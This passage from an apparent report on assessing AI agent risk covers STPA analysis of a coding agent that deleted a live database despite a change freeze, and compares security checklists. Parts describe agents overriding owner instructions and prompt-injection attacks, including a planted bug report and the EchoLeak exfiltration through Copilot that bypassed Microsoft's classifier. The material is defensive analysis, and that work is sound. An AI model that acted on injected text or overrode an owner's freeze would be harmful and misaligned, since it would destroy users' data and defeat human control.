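The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a constraint. In the handbook, "aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes a requirement that aircraft satisfy them. The database example has two hazards:

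| Hazard | Losses it can lead to | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| **H1:** Live records change without the owner's approval | L1, L2 | Live records must change only with the owner's approval |
| **H2:** Nobody can return the live records to their last correct state | L1 | The owner must always be able to return the live records to their last correct state |

The inversion gives the designers something to build and test, though it adds no information. Analysts can also write constraints for when prevention has failed. For instance, if two aircraft come too close, something must detect it and prevent a collision. Similarly, for H1, the system must detect an unapproved change and reverse it before anyone relies on the altered records.

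None of these constraints specifies a solution. Leveson and Thomas warn that writing "install a collision avoidance system" at this stage can keep designers from noticing a better idea. "Back up the database every night" would have the same drawback. It would also be an incomplete answer to H2, because the owner could still lose a day's records.

### Step 2: the control structure

The control structure is a diagram of who can direct whom, with authority running from top to bottom. Downward arrows are commands and upward arrows are feedback. The diagram leaves out the cables and servers that carry these messages.

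In the example, the owner is at the top and gives tasks to the agent, which reports back in a chat window. The agent can start the test runner, which runs the application's tests and returns a list of passes and failures. It can also send commands to the database through a permission layer, which forwards the commands that the agent's account has the right to run and blocks the rest. The database is at the bottom and returns query results and error messages. The owner can bypass the agent only by using the platform's settings page to restore a snapshot, an earlier saved copy of the database.

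Five commands are enough to show the method:

1. The owner freezes all changes.
2. The owner restores a snapshot.
3. The agent runs the tests.
4. The agent deletes records.
5. The permission layer blocks a command.

Leveson and Thomas remark that drawing the structure can make an overlooked flaw obvious. Here, the owner sends the freeze to the agent, but only the permission layer can block a command, and no arrow connects the owner to that layer. The freeze therefore works only if the agent cooperates.

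The handbook also specifies that an arrow means only that one party can send the other a command, not that the other will obey. The later steps examine what happens if the command has no effect. This suits language models, which can receive a clear instruction and still act against it.

A real analysis would cover more commands, such as editing code and publishing a new version, and often more controllers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a coding agent inside a generic AI company. It places a safety and security team above the software engineer, the engineer above the agent, and the company's codebase at the bottom. The safety team can shut down a running copy of the agent.

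### Step 3: unsafe control actions

A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- Not giving it leads to a hazard.
- Giving it leads to a hazard.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

The analyst asks about all four for every command, so five commands produce twenty questions. The table shows one answer of each kind.

| Command | How it is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
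|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes records | Given | **U1:** The agent deletes records without the owner's approval while its connection points to the live database | H1 |
| The permission layer blocks a command | Not given | **U2:** The permission layer does not block a deletion from the live database during a freeze | H1 |
| The owner restores a snapshot | Too late | **U3:** The owner orders the restoration after the last correct snapshot has expired | H2 |
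| The owner freezes all changes | Stopped too soon | **U4:** The owner lifts the freeze while the agent still has an unapproved deletion in its plan | H1 |

Each entry has five parts: the controller, the command, how the command is unsafe, the context and the hazard. The context matters most, because a command that is unsafe in every context should not be in the design. For example, "change nothing" was the right command for SaaStr's database but was disastrous for the English reactor.

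The context has to describe the true state of the system rather than what the controller believes. "The agent deletes records because it thinks they are test data" would be a mistake in this table because it mixes the unsafe command with one possible cause, and an analyst who wrote it might not look for other causes.

Some of the twenty questions have no answer and others have several. Leveson and Thomas find that giving a brake command is unsafe in three cases: when the aircraft is taking off normally, when the braking is too weak on landing, and when the braking is uneven and turns the aircraft. Deletion also varies in extent, since a command meant to remove one test customer could match every customer in the table.

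The questions are also useful for commands that seem harmless, such as running the tests. Some test suites empty their tables before they start, so if the test runner used the live database, the agent could cause H1 without sending a delete command. An analyst whose hazard mentioned only the agent's access to the database could easily have missed this.

The last of the four ways applies only to commands with a duration. A freeze clearly has one. A large deletion does too, and if it stops halfway, it could leave orders in the database without the customers who placed them. Because cases like deletion are easy to miss, the handbook tells analysts to recheck every question they have marked as not applicable.

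Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as "provably complete". There may be no fifth way for a command to be unsafe, but the analyst still has to think of the contexts, and may miss the expired snapshot or the test suite.

### Step 4: loss scenarios

The analyst now explains how each unsafe control action could happen. A controller might give a bad command because it has broken down, its decision rules are flawed, another controller gave it a bad command, or its process model is wrong. The analyst also considers good commands that have no effect, such as a brake command that never reaches the brakes.

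A process model can be wrong even when all the feedback is accurate. In one of the handbook's scenarios, an aircraft has just landed and its anti-skid system is releasing and reapplying the brakes. The wheel-speed signal briefly drops to zero. The automatic brake controller then registers the aircraft as stopped, so it doesn't brake, although the aircraft is still moving.

An empty query result is ambiguous in a similar way. It could mean that the database holds nothing worth keeping, or that the agent looked in the wrong table. This ambiguity leads to a scenario for U1:

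> The owner has declared a freeze in the chat window. The agent is working on a task that seems to need a clean database. It queries one table, gets no rows and concludes that the database is a disposable development copy. It is connected to the live database, but neither the connection nor the query result identifies the data as live. The test runner reports only passes and failures, so it doesn't reveal the mistake either. The agent sends a delete command. The permission layer has no information about the freeze, so it confirms that the agent's account may delete records and forwards the command, which deletes the customer records.

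The agent sent the command because of what it believed, and it kept that belief because it received no feedback to correct it. The command succeeded because the permission layer allowed it. The freeze was a good command, but it had no effect because it existed only as a sentence the agent had read. The owner also had a faulty process model, because they believed the freeze was in force and received no feedback showing that it wasn't.

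Leveson and Thomas say that the most common mistake in this step is to list separate factors instead of writing a scenario. A list of "shared database", "ambiguous query result" and "agent error" would be accurate here, but it wouldn't show that the permission layer would have forwarded the command no matter how many times the owner had declared the freeze.

Nobody knows whether Replit's agent held such a belief, but the analyst doesn't need to know. They look for beliefs that would make the command reasonable and ask what feedback would correct them. They should also write a second scenario in which the agent has correct information about the database and deletes the records anyway, perhaps because it gives more weight to its task than to a freeze instruction surrounded by thousands of lines of other text. Labelling the database as live would help only in the first scenario, because the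 flaw in the second is in the agent's decision rules.

A safety engineer who is used to valves and brakes may not think of causes like these. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists AI-related prompts for each part of the loop, including the decision rules, the process model and the sensors. The prompts cover a simple control system in operation and do not fully address systems with several agents.

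### From scenarios to constraints

Inverting U1 gives the constraint that the agent must not delete live records without the owner's approval. By itself, this only restates the freeze, and a designer could paste it into the agent's instructions and be no safer than before. The scenarios are more useful because they show what else has to change.

| Cause in the scenarios | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The permission layer checks only the account's rights | It must block every deletion from the live database that the owner has not approved |
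| The freeze reaches only the agent | The freeze must take effect in the permission layer, and the owner must be able to see whether it is in force |
| Nothing identifies the data as live | The agent must receive the identity of the database before it can send a delete command |
| The owner learns about snapshots from the agent | The platform must show the owner directly which snapshots exist and when they expire |

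The last constraint comes from U3. If an owner asks the agent whether recovery is possible and gets a wrong answer, as Lemkin did, they may not try recovery until the snapshot is gone.

Doshi and colleagues argue that a layer independent of the agent should enforce such constraints by checking each tool call before it runs. They sort calls into four groups: those to block, those to require, those to allow without asking, and those that need the user's confirmation. In the database example, the layer could block all deletions during a freeze, require a snapshot before any change to table structure, allow anything on a development copy, and ask the owner to confirm other deletions from live data. Limiting confirmation to those deletions matters because people who have to approve every action soon stop reading the requests.

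Designers can also satisfy the first constraint by giving the agent no credentials for the live database. Replit did something similar when it separated its development and production databases. Writing the constraint before choosing a solution lets designers consider either design.

Hindsight makes this analysis look easier than it would have been before the incident. The five commands include deletion and restoration because both turned out to matter at SaaStr, and the scenario follows an event that had already happened. An analyst without that knowledge would have had dozens of commands to consider and no indication of which to examine closely.

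The handbook partly answers this objection with a rule that analysts may not drop an unsafe control action because a safeguard seems to prevent it, since STPA considers the worst case and safeguards can fail. Under this rule, U1 would have stayed in the table even though SaaStr believed it had separate databases. The analyst would then have had to ask how the agent's commands could reach live data despite the separation, a question that points to the configuration.

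### STPA-Sec and deliberate attack

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) extends the method to security as STPA-Sec, which shifts attention from the threat that triggers a loss to the system structure that allowed a vulnerable state to arise.

Accounting for deliberate attack changes the procedure very little. The analyst draws the same control structure and looks for unsafe control actions in the same way, then considers attack as an additional cause in step 4. Leveson and Thomas ask whether an adversary could have introduced the flaw in the controller's decision rules. They also ask whether one could forge, alter, intercept or read the feedback or commands, or interfere with the controlled process.

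In the example, an attacker could use prompt injection by posting a bug report saying that the project's database is a scratch copy and that developers should reset it before each fix. The agent reads the report while working on the bug, forms the same false belief as in the scenario without an attacker, and runs the same delete command, which causes the same loss. A permission layer that blocks unapproved deletions prevents the loss in both scenarios.

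STPA-Sec does not include a list of possible attacks. The analyst has to know already that a bug report can contain instructions, or learn this from a source such as ATLAS.

*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* instead criticizes STPA-Sec for neglecting concerns that matter for security but not for safety, such as confidentiality, and for giving too little guidance on information security. The first criticism seems overstated, at least for the 2018 handbook, which lists leaks of sensitive information among possible losses and includes the question of whether an adversary could read the feedback.

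The complaint about guidance is stronger, as the worked example illustrates. None of the five commands involves reading data. If the agent copied customer records into a test log that every contractor could open, the twenty questions would probably miss it, because they concern commands and the log is feedback. An analyst could add "the agent reads records" as a sixth command, but the procedure doesn't prompt them to. Following the data as well as the commands would make the leak easier to find. Doshi and colleagues do this by labelling data as private or public and blocking private data from tools that send information outside.

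### STECA and FRAM

STPA can begin before anyone has designed the system in detail, as long as the analyst can name at least one controller, one command and one controlled process. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Fleming developed in the 2015 MIT thesis *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*, starts from a document that describes how a future system should operate. The analyst builds a control model from the text, checks whether each control loop is complete, whether someone holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers can coordinate, and records anything missing as a finding. For example, the policy "agents must respect change freezes" would contain a command but would not name anyone to enforce it or include feedback to show whether it worked. Carlucci and colleagues apply the method to AI companies by treating their published safety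 frameworks, along with related reports and laws, as designs. They first record what these documents leave unspecified, then compare the resulting requirements with other evidence, such as whistleblowers' accounts, and mark each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. They point out that a company may have an internal owner for a task without naming one publicly, so an omission in the documents doesn't prove that the task has no owner.

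Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Carlucci and colleagues take from Erik Hollnagel, to look for accidents in which no command was clearly wrong. The analyst divides the work into functions, such as writing code or reviewing it, and describes each by up to six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. The output of one function can be the input or control of another, so ordinary variation in one can affect others. The analyst then asks what happens when several functions are done loosely, but still acceptably, at the same time. In the database example, the owner might approve deletions more quickly after fifty harmless ones, while the platform's staff grant a few exceptions to the permission layer to save time. Each change would be reasonable on its own, but together they could remove the protection the constraints were meant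 to provide. FRAM works best when the analyst can watch people do the work. Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, so they could describe how such drift might develop in an AI company but could not confirm that it was happening.

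## How does working from a list change what assessors find?

Assessors who work without a list have to rely on memory, and people remember dramatic events best. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, estimated the frequency of 41 causes of death. They judged accidents to be as deadly as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many people, and homicides to be about as common as fatal strokes, although strokes killed 11 times as many. Two newspapers the researchers examined had printed about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease.

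A security list can correct this kind of error by reminding assessors of dull problems. People rarely tell stories about a coding agent that ran in a loop all weekend and produced a large bill, but an assessor who has just read OWASP's entry on unbounded consumption can check whether the agent has a spending limit. But the same psychologists found that people who receive an incomplete list give too little weight to what it omits.

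### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what one victim can pass on to the next through a list. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished its patch in May, and Aim Labs published the details on 11 June.

Copilot answers a question by first looking up relevant material in the user's mail and files and adding it to the prompt. An attacker could therefore email an employee instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, it could retrieve the email together with confidential documents. Following the instructions, Copilot put confidential data into a web address under the attacker's influence. Displaying the answer then sent the data in a request to that address, without the employee clicking anything.

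Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about the security of language models, called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack that had already worked on a dozen products. He says that any system is vulnerable if it combines access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker and a way to send data out. Even without having studied those products, a reviewer who took OWASP's prompt injection entry seriously would have asked whether a stranger could put text in front of Copilot, and anyone with the employee's email address could.

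Microsoft had evidently asked that question too. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes the attack as a chain of bypasses that defeated both a classifier Microsoft had built to catch injected prompts and a filter that removed suspicious links. So the entry led to the right question, but Microsoft's answer was incomplete. An assessor who wrote "prompt injection: classifier in place" would have dealt with the entry and missed the leak. To find it, they would also have needed to ask what Copilot could do once an email had fooled the classifier.

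Going entry by entry makes that second question easier to skip. Willison's three conditions fall under different headings in OWASP's list, and each looks acceptable alone. An office assistant is supposed to read email and have access to private files, but the combination becomes dangerous if the assistant can also send data out. An assessor therefore has to consider the entries together.

### Shared names and repeatable tests

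Once people have a name for a type of attack, they can build tests for it and run them again whenever the model changes. Kumar and colleagues describe two such test suites. AgentDojo contains 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases in simulated workplaces. It checks the state of the workplace afterwards to detect whether the agent carried out the attacker's request, regardless of what the agent said in its reply. InjecAgent pairs each of 17 tools that a user might want with each of 62 things an attacker might want, which gives 1,054 cases. A developer can use suites like these to learn overnight whether an update has made an agent easier to hijack, which takes less effort than answering most security questions about AI.

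The tests also reflect the assumptions of the people who named the attack. In all 1,054 InjecAgent cases, the attacker's instruction arrives in the output of one of the user's tools. Kumar and colleagues' catalogue, which covers physical machines as well as language-model agents, has 92 records of failures with no adversary, and 87 of those caused real harm. InjecAgent tests none of the mechanisms behind these failures. An agent could pass every case and still delete a customer's database with no attacker involved. To test for that, developers would have to vary the agent's workload, permissions and environment without planting any hostile text.

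Choosing a different list changes what an assessor is likely to test. Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, took 52 case studies from ATLAS and sorted them under the headings of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications. The two lists matched substantially but unevenly, and the mismatches were of three kinds:

- ATLAS had few cases for some of OWASP's categories.
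- Some vulnerabilities were specific to one modality, meaning one kind of input or output, such as images.
- Attackers' preparations before an attack had no place in OWASP's list.

Part of the difference between the lists comes from their scope. ATLAS covers AI of every kind, so it includes attacks on image recognisers that a list about language models leaves out. The gap in coverage of attackers' preparation matters more in practice. In the PoisonGPT exercise, the researchers needed their lookalike account before anyone could download the altered model. An assessor with only the OWASP list would probably check where the company gets its models, while one who also used ATLAS might think to look for lookalike accounts before an employee finds one.

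Comparing two lists this way shows only what one has and the other lacks. Every ATLAS case study involves an adversary, so the 52 cases could not have shown whether both lists neglect accidents.

### Turning attack steps into numbers

Lists of attack steps also help assessors quantify some risks. In the usual procedure, as Carlucci and colleagues describe it, assessors split a threat into steps, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has done this for the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. It used the standard set of steps in MITRE's ATT&CK, and its estimators could base their figures on decades of records about real attackers.

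An example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose criminals make 100 serious attempts a year to steal data from companies in some industry. They get into the network in 40% of attempts, find valuable data in 50% of those break-ins, and get it out before anyone stops them in 25% of the cases where they find it. The expected number of thefts is

100 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 5 a year.

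If each theft costs $2 million, the annual loss is $10 million. If a new AI model writes such convincing emails that criminals get in 60% of the time, thefts rise to 7.5 a year and the loss to $15 million, so the model adds $5 million of risk a year. Someone who disagrees can say which percentage they dispute, and the developer can see which safeguard would lower the total most.

Carlucci and colleagues argue that every stage of the numerical procedure fails for loss of control. For AI that a company runs internally, they use the term to mean that people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes to code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. No established framework divides the path to such an outcome into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred from which to estimate a rate, and tests of a model's tendency to behave dangerously are too immature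 to supply the missing probabilities.

The lack of past cases is weak evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. If an event has not happened in *n* years of operation, the standard 95% upper limit on its annual probability is about 3/*n*. With 300 company-years, that would be 1% a year, which is very high for a catastrophe. This limit holds only if the years are comparable, and companies replace their models every few months and give them more access over time. Smaller failures, such as the deletions in Kumar and colleagues' catalogue, might one day be used to estimate rates for some of the steps, if someone also counts the agent runs that went well.

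A company that ranks its risks by number will have a figure for cyber misuse and a blank for loss of control. People can easily treat the blank as a small number, particularly when dividing up a budget. The method doesn't justify this, because the blank reflects the state of the evidence, not the size of the risk.

The figures for well-mapped risks need caution too. Engineers in the 1970s understood nuclear reactors far better than anyone understands AI agents, and the US government's *Reactor Safety Study* used detailed diagrams of possible failures to calculate the probability of a core melt. Yet a review committee concluded in 1978 that it was "certain that the error bands are understated", as Slovic and colleagues report. They also describe a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency core cooling systems at once, because the electrical cables for the safety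 systems ran too close together. If five independent systems each fail in one emergency out of a hundred, all five will fail together in one out of ten billion. That calculation doesn't apply when one fire can damage all five. Likewise, the percentages for a cyberattack are misleading if a stolen administrator password gets the attacker through every step.

### Estimating what a list leaves out

In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published an experiment that tested how well people notice that a list is incomplete. It used a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. Students received a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and were asked how many of 100 imagined delayed trips were due to each branch. One group saw all six main branches, and two other groups each saw a tree with three removed. Every tree ended with a category called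 "All Other Problems", and the instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover everything.

If the students had allowed for the missing branches, the share they gave to "All Other Problems" would have grown by the amount the first group gave to those branches. The table shows the average answers in per cent.

| Cause of the failure | Full tree (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29 students) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 students) |
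|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief, such as vandalism | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| *What "other" should have been* | | *46.8* | *61.1* |

Students who were not shown the starting, ignition and mischief branches should have moved 39 points into "All Other Problems". They moved only about 6 and spread the rest over the branches they were shown. In a second study, people shown a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. If assessors behave in the same way, a list with important omissions could make a product look safer and draw attention to the wrong parts of it.

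The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Thirteen mechanics saw the full tree and sixteen saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The second group gave "All Other Problems" 21.5%, when the first group's answers implied it should get 44.1%. The mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing share into "All Other Problems", while students with the same tree moved about a sixth, so it seems a little harsh that Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. The groups were small, but a later experiment had a similar result. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, although they still did not adjust fully.

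*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for this effect, called availability, ambiguity and credibility. The availability explanation is that people don't think of causes that are not on the page. If that is right, assessors should write down their own ideas before they open the list. The ambiguity explanation is that people are unsure where a cause belongs. Someone might remember that a bad connection can stop a car's starting system from working, but put it under "battery" because the tree has no better place for it. The credibility explanation is that people may assume the tree was drawn by an expert who would have included anything important. This would be the most worrying explanation for lists from OWASP and MITRE, which people use in large part because of their reputations.

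### Checklists against other methods of inspection

The fault-tree subjects estimated proportions and were not asked to search for anything, but software researchers have studied searching directly. Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili published an experiment in 1995 in which 48 graduate students looked for faults in written software requirements. Porter and Votta repeated it with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telephone equipment maker, and reported the results in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*.

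The reviewers worked in teams of three. Each reviewer read a document alone for up to two hours, and then the team met to combine their findings. One document described a water-level monitor for a steam generator and had 42 known faults. The other described a car's cruise control and had 26. The researchers had not planted any of the faults.

Every reviewer received a classification of faults into eight types, such as missing functions and inconsistent information. The "ad hoc" teams got nothing else. The checklist teams also got questions that the researchers had compiled from several industrial checklists. Such questions typically ask whether all interfaces are clearly defined. Each member of the scenario teams had one narrow job, such as finding inconsistent data types, and a step-by-step procedure for doing it. The table shows the average percentage of known faults that teams found.

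| Reviewers and document | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water-level monitor | 43 | 41 | 57 |
| Students, cruise control | 31 | 24 | 45 |
| Professionals, water-level monitor | 24 | 17 | 43 |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27 | 15 | 33 |

Scenarios performed best and the checklist worst in every row, even though the researchers estimated that the three scenario procedures together addressed only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. The checklist's deficit was statistically significant among the professionals but not among the students. Meetings produced no net gain. The professional teams discovered about 5% of the faults at their meetings, but failed to record about 7% that a member had already found alone.

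The experiment doesn't quite show that lists make people worse at searching, because the ad hoc reviewers also had a list, of the eight types of fault. The checklist added a page of general questions, which may have used up time that the other reviewers spent reading. The researchers also made the scenarios by replacing checklist items with procedures, so the winning method was itself a list, with each entry rewritten as instructions for one person.

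The sample was also small, with six professional teams each doing two inspections, so each method had only four results. Teams that began with scenarios had to use them again in their second inspection, because they might otherwise have carried the technique over to another method. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore can't rule out that those teams were simply better inspectors.

#### Later experiments

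Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, repeated the experiment with the original materials and found no evidence that scenarios worked better. They proposed several hypotheses for the difference and mentioned that the materials had been hard to apply in a setting with a different culture and skills. They did confirm that meetings do not improve the detection rate.

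Perspective-based reading is a related technique in which each reviewer reads as someone who will have to use the document, such as a tester. *An internally replicated quasi-experimental comparison of checklist and perspective-based reading* covers three studies in which a total of 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom inspected code. Teams that read from different perspectives found more distinct defects than teams with checklists. In an experiment with design diagrams, described in *Using Inspection Technology (2000)*, teams found 58% of the defects by perspective-based reading and 43% with a checklist. Together, the results favour giving each reviewer a specific task over giving everyone the same general questions. Lanubile and Visaggio's result shows that the advantage isn't guaranteed, and it may depend on how well the tasks suit the reviewers.

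The closest of these experiments to security assessment used STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six kinds of threat, which include tampering and information disclosure. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015), 57 master's students applied STRIDE to the design of a software system. Most of the threats they reported were valid, but they overlooked many others. No group worked without STRIDE, so the study can't show whether the list caused these omissions or whether the students would have missed even more without it.

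### Do the results apply to AI assessors?

None of these subjects was assessing AI. A requirements document doesn't change between readings, and researchers can count its faults, but an AI agent may respond differently to identical requests, and many of its failures appear only when someone runs it. Testing an agent also produces surprises that reading documents does not, and these could lead an assessor away from the list. A list might therefore be less restrictive in AI assessment than in reviews of requirements documents.

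The use of students is a smaller problem than it might appear, because the methods came out in the same order among the professionals at Lucent, although they found fewer faults than the students. Expertise helped more in the fault-tree studies, where the mechanics moved further towards the right answer. It's doubtful how far this applies to AI assessors. Mechanics with 15 years' experience have seen many cars that would not start, but nobody has worked that long with agents that can delete a database.

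The quality of the list probably matters a great deal. Fischhoff and his colleagues removed branches that the first group had estimated to account for 39% and 53% of failures. People who overlook what is missing from such a list will make a large error, but they will make only a small one if the list omits 2%. Nobody knows what share of failures OWASP's lists omit.

AI security lists are also more concrete than the checklist at Lucent. OWASP's entries include attack scenarios, and an ATLAS technique can be specific enough for a tester to try directly. An assessor can make an entry more specific by turning it into a procedure. "Check for prompt injection" leaves testers to work out a method, but a procedure could assign one tester to email the assistant, asking it to put the subject line of the user's latest message into a web address, and then check the server's log for a request to that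 address. Going by the Lucent results, testers should find more with the procedure. Those results don't support STPA, however, because none of the teams began from losses or drew a control structure.

A direct experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could build an agent with a known set of failures, half of them covered by OWASP's entries, and randomly assign professional assessors to work with the list, with procedures made from it, or with neither. The group with the list would presumably find more of the covered failures. The number of uncovered failures they found would matter more. If they found fewer of these than the group with neither, the list would have drawn their attention away from failures they could otherwise have noticed.

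## How can one tell whether a list misses failures?

An experiment like that would need a set of failures that researchers had already sorted into covered and uncovered. The sorting is hard because an assessor can miss a failure for several reasons. The list may have no entry that fits the failure, or it may have one that fits in hindsight but gave nobody a reason to look for the problem beforehand. Sometimes the entry ranks so low that nobody gets to it, or the tests based on it leave the case out.

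### Four ways to miss a failure

Some people come to depend on a companion chatbot for emotional support and withdraw from friends and family. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly documented incidents and found 54 in which users had become unhealthily dependent on an AI system for support or judgement. OWASP's agentic Top 10 has no entry for such dependence. The nearest entry, on human-agent trust, covers a person who approves something harmful because the agent seems reliable. A company that assessed its chatbot with this list alone would therefore miss emotional dependence, though OWASP could fairly reply that it isn't a security problem.

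An entry that fits a failure only in hindsight is harder to spot. Microsoft's Copilot kept returning stored copies of code from the code-sharing site GitHub after the owners had made the code private or deleted it. Keys, tokens and internal packages from more than 20,000 projects remained accessible. OWASP's entry on sensitive information disclosure describes this leak well, but an assessor who started from that entry would probably have checked only whether Copilot could open private projects, and found that it couldn't. To find the leak, they would have had to ask what Copilot still held from when the code was public.

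The Replit deletion shows how an entry's low rank can matter. In July 2025, OWASP's then-current list for LLM applications ranked excessive agency sixth. A team working down the list with time for only five entries would have missed the one that best fits the deletion.

Tests can also be narrower than the entry they are based on. Suppose a team tests its agent for OWASP's entry on tool misuse with a thousand planted instructions. The agent ignores them all, and the team marks the entry as done. The agent could still wipe a drive when its user asks it to clear a project's cache, as Google's Antigravity reportedly did. The entry covers that accident because it doesn't require an attacker, but the team tested only planted instructions.

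Sorting past incidents under a list's headings can reveal missing entries but little else. Comparing tests with incidents can reveal gaps in the tests. Judging a ranking requires knowing how often each failure happens and how much damage it does. To find out whether an entry prompts assessors to ask the right question, researchers have to watch them use it on a system whose failures the assessors don't yet know.

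### Scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats

Another way to look for missing entries is to list many threats and count how many each framework addresses. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) did this for 16 security and governance frameworks, in response to a request for information from NIST, the American standards agency.

The researchers first compiled an 86-chapter technical description of systems in which several agents work together. They then had a generative model go through it part by part, propose threats and explain how each differed from the threats to a single AI model. This produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an Nvidia certification in agentic AI did the first review, and the researchers organised the threats into 193 items in nine categories. They scored every framework on every item: 1 for minimal guidance,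 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for direct and specific mitigation. A framework "covers" an item if it scores 2 or 3.

OWASP's agentic work came first and ATLAS fourth. The item counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Guidance on the 193 items | OWASP's agentic work | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (score 3) | 28 items (14.5%) | 19 items (9.8%) |
| Indirect (score 2) | 98 items (50.8%) | 83 items (43.0%) |
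| Coverage (score 2 or 3) | 126 items (65.3%) | 102 items (52.8%) |
| Minimal (score 1) | 67 items (34.7%) | 91 items (47.2%) |

So OWASP's coverage is only indirect for more than three-quarters of the threats it covers. For a developer who wants a specific countermeasure, the 14.5% is the more relevant figure. The 65.3% is closer to the share of threats on which a reader who already has the threat in mind would find something relevant.

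The paper's abstract also states that no framework covers a majority of any single category, but the paper's category scores contradict this. Covered items score 2 or 3 and the rest score 1, so if a framework covers a share *p* of a category's items, its average for that category can't be higher than 1 + 2*p*. OWASP's work averages 2.16 on identity and provenance, so it must cover at least 58% of that category's items. The abstract's claim seems to come from averaging each category's scores over all 16 frameworks.

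#### The yardstick is also a list

The result depends on how Nguyen and colleagues divided up the threats. Their categories contain between 7 and 34 items each. A framework that covered all 7 items on injection and none of the 34 on non-determinism (an agent's tendency to behave differently when given the same input) would cover 17% of the 41 items in those two categories. If the researchers had split injection into 34 items and non-determinism into 7, the same framework would cover 83%.

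The choice of threats matters as much. The researchers told the model to reason like an adversary, so the threats they use to judge the lists favor attacks, as the security lists do. They also say the threats are plausible but not necessarily confirmed vulnerabilities. Some are familiar, such as people approving requests without reading them. Others are only loosely related to security, such as customer-service agents whose priorities shift during a conversation because different regional teams supplied the training data.

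Five items scored 1 in all 16 frameworks, so they are candidates for missing entries. Three concern two specialised planning methods, Monte Carlo tree search and hierarchical task networks. Another is a catch-all heading, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", and it's hard to see how any framework could give specific guidance on that. It isn't possible to tell from the scores whether these are real gaps or whether the model proposed threats that few working agents face.

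The same list can score very differently when someone else chooses the criteria. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) compared frameworks on seven dimensions they chose themselves, and only Cisco's own framework earned a "Yes" on all seven. They gave ATLAS a "No" for multi-agent systems and tools, but Nguyen and colleagues rank it first of 16 for the exploitation of trust between agents.

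### The Agent Incident Registry

Real events avoid one of these problems because they are clearly plausible. Kumar and colleagues assembled the Agent Incident Registry from 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability advisories, vendors' disclosures, academic demonstrations, press reports and court records. They froze it for analysis in September 2026. The search produced 602 candidates, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Each record needed a source that the researchers could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation establishing the event or flaw. They left another 52 leads out of the statistics because those leads lacked this support.

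Each record covers one event, campaign or vulnerability, however many people it affected, so a malware campaign with thousands of victims counts the same as one lost database. The researchers left out deepfakes, bias audits and most cases in which someone only got a chatbot to produce forbidden text.

The coding rules separate facts that news stories tend to combine. One field records whether a real party suffered harm, and another records how the event became public. A third separates cases where the agent acted from cases where someone targeted the AI or a person acted on its output. If the source doesn't establish a fact, the field stays marked unknown.

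| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Disclosures and demonstrations make up 59% of the records but account for only five cases of real harm. Anyone using such records to decide what belongs on a list will therefore get very different results from counting all records than from counting only those with real harm. Failures without an adversary are 19% of all records but 47% of those with real harm. Part of that gap comes from physical machines, which account for 44 of the 92 no-adversary records, according to the registry's breakdown. Without physical machines, the shares are 11% and 31%, so counting only records with real harm still nearly triples the apparent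 importance of these failures.

#### Why every record got a label

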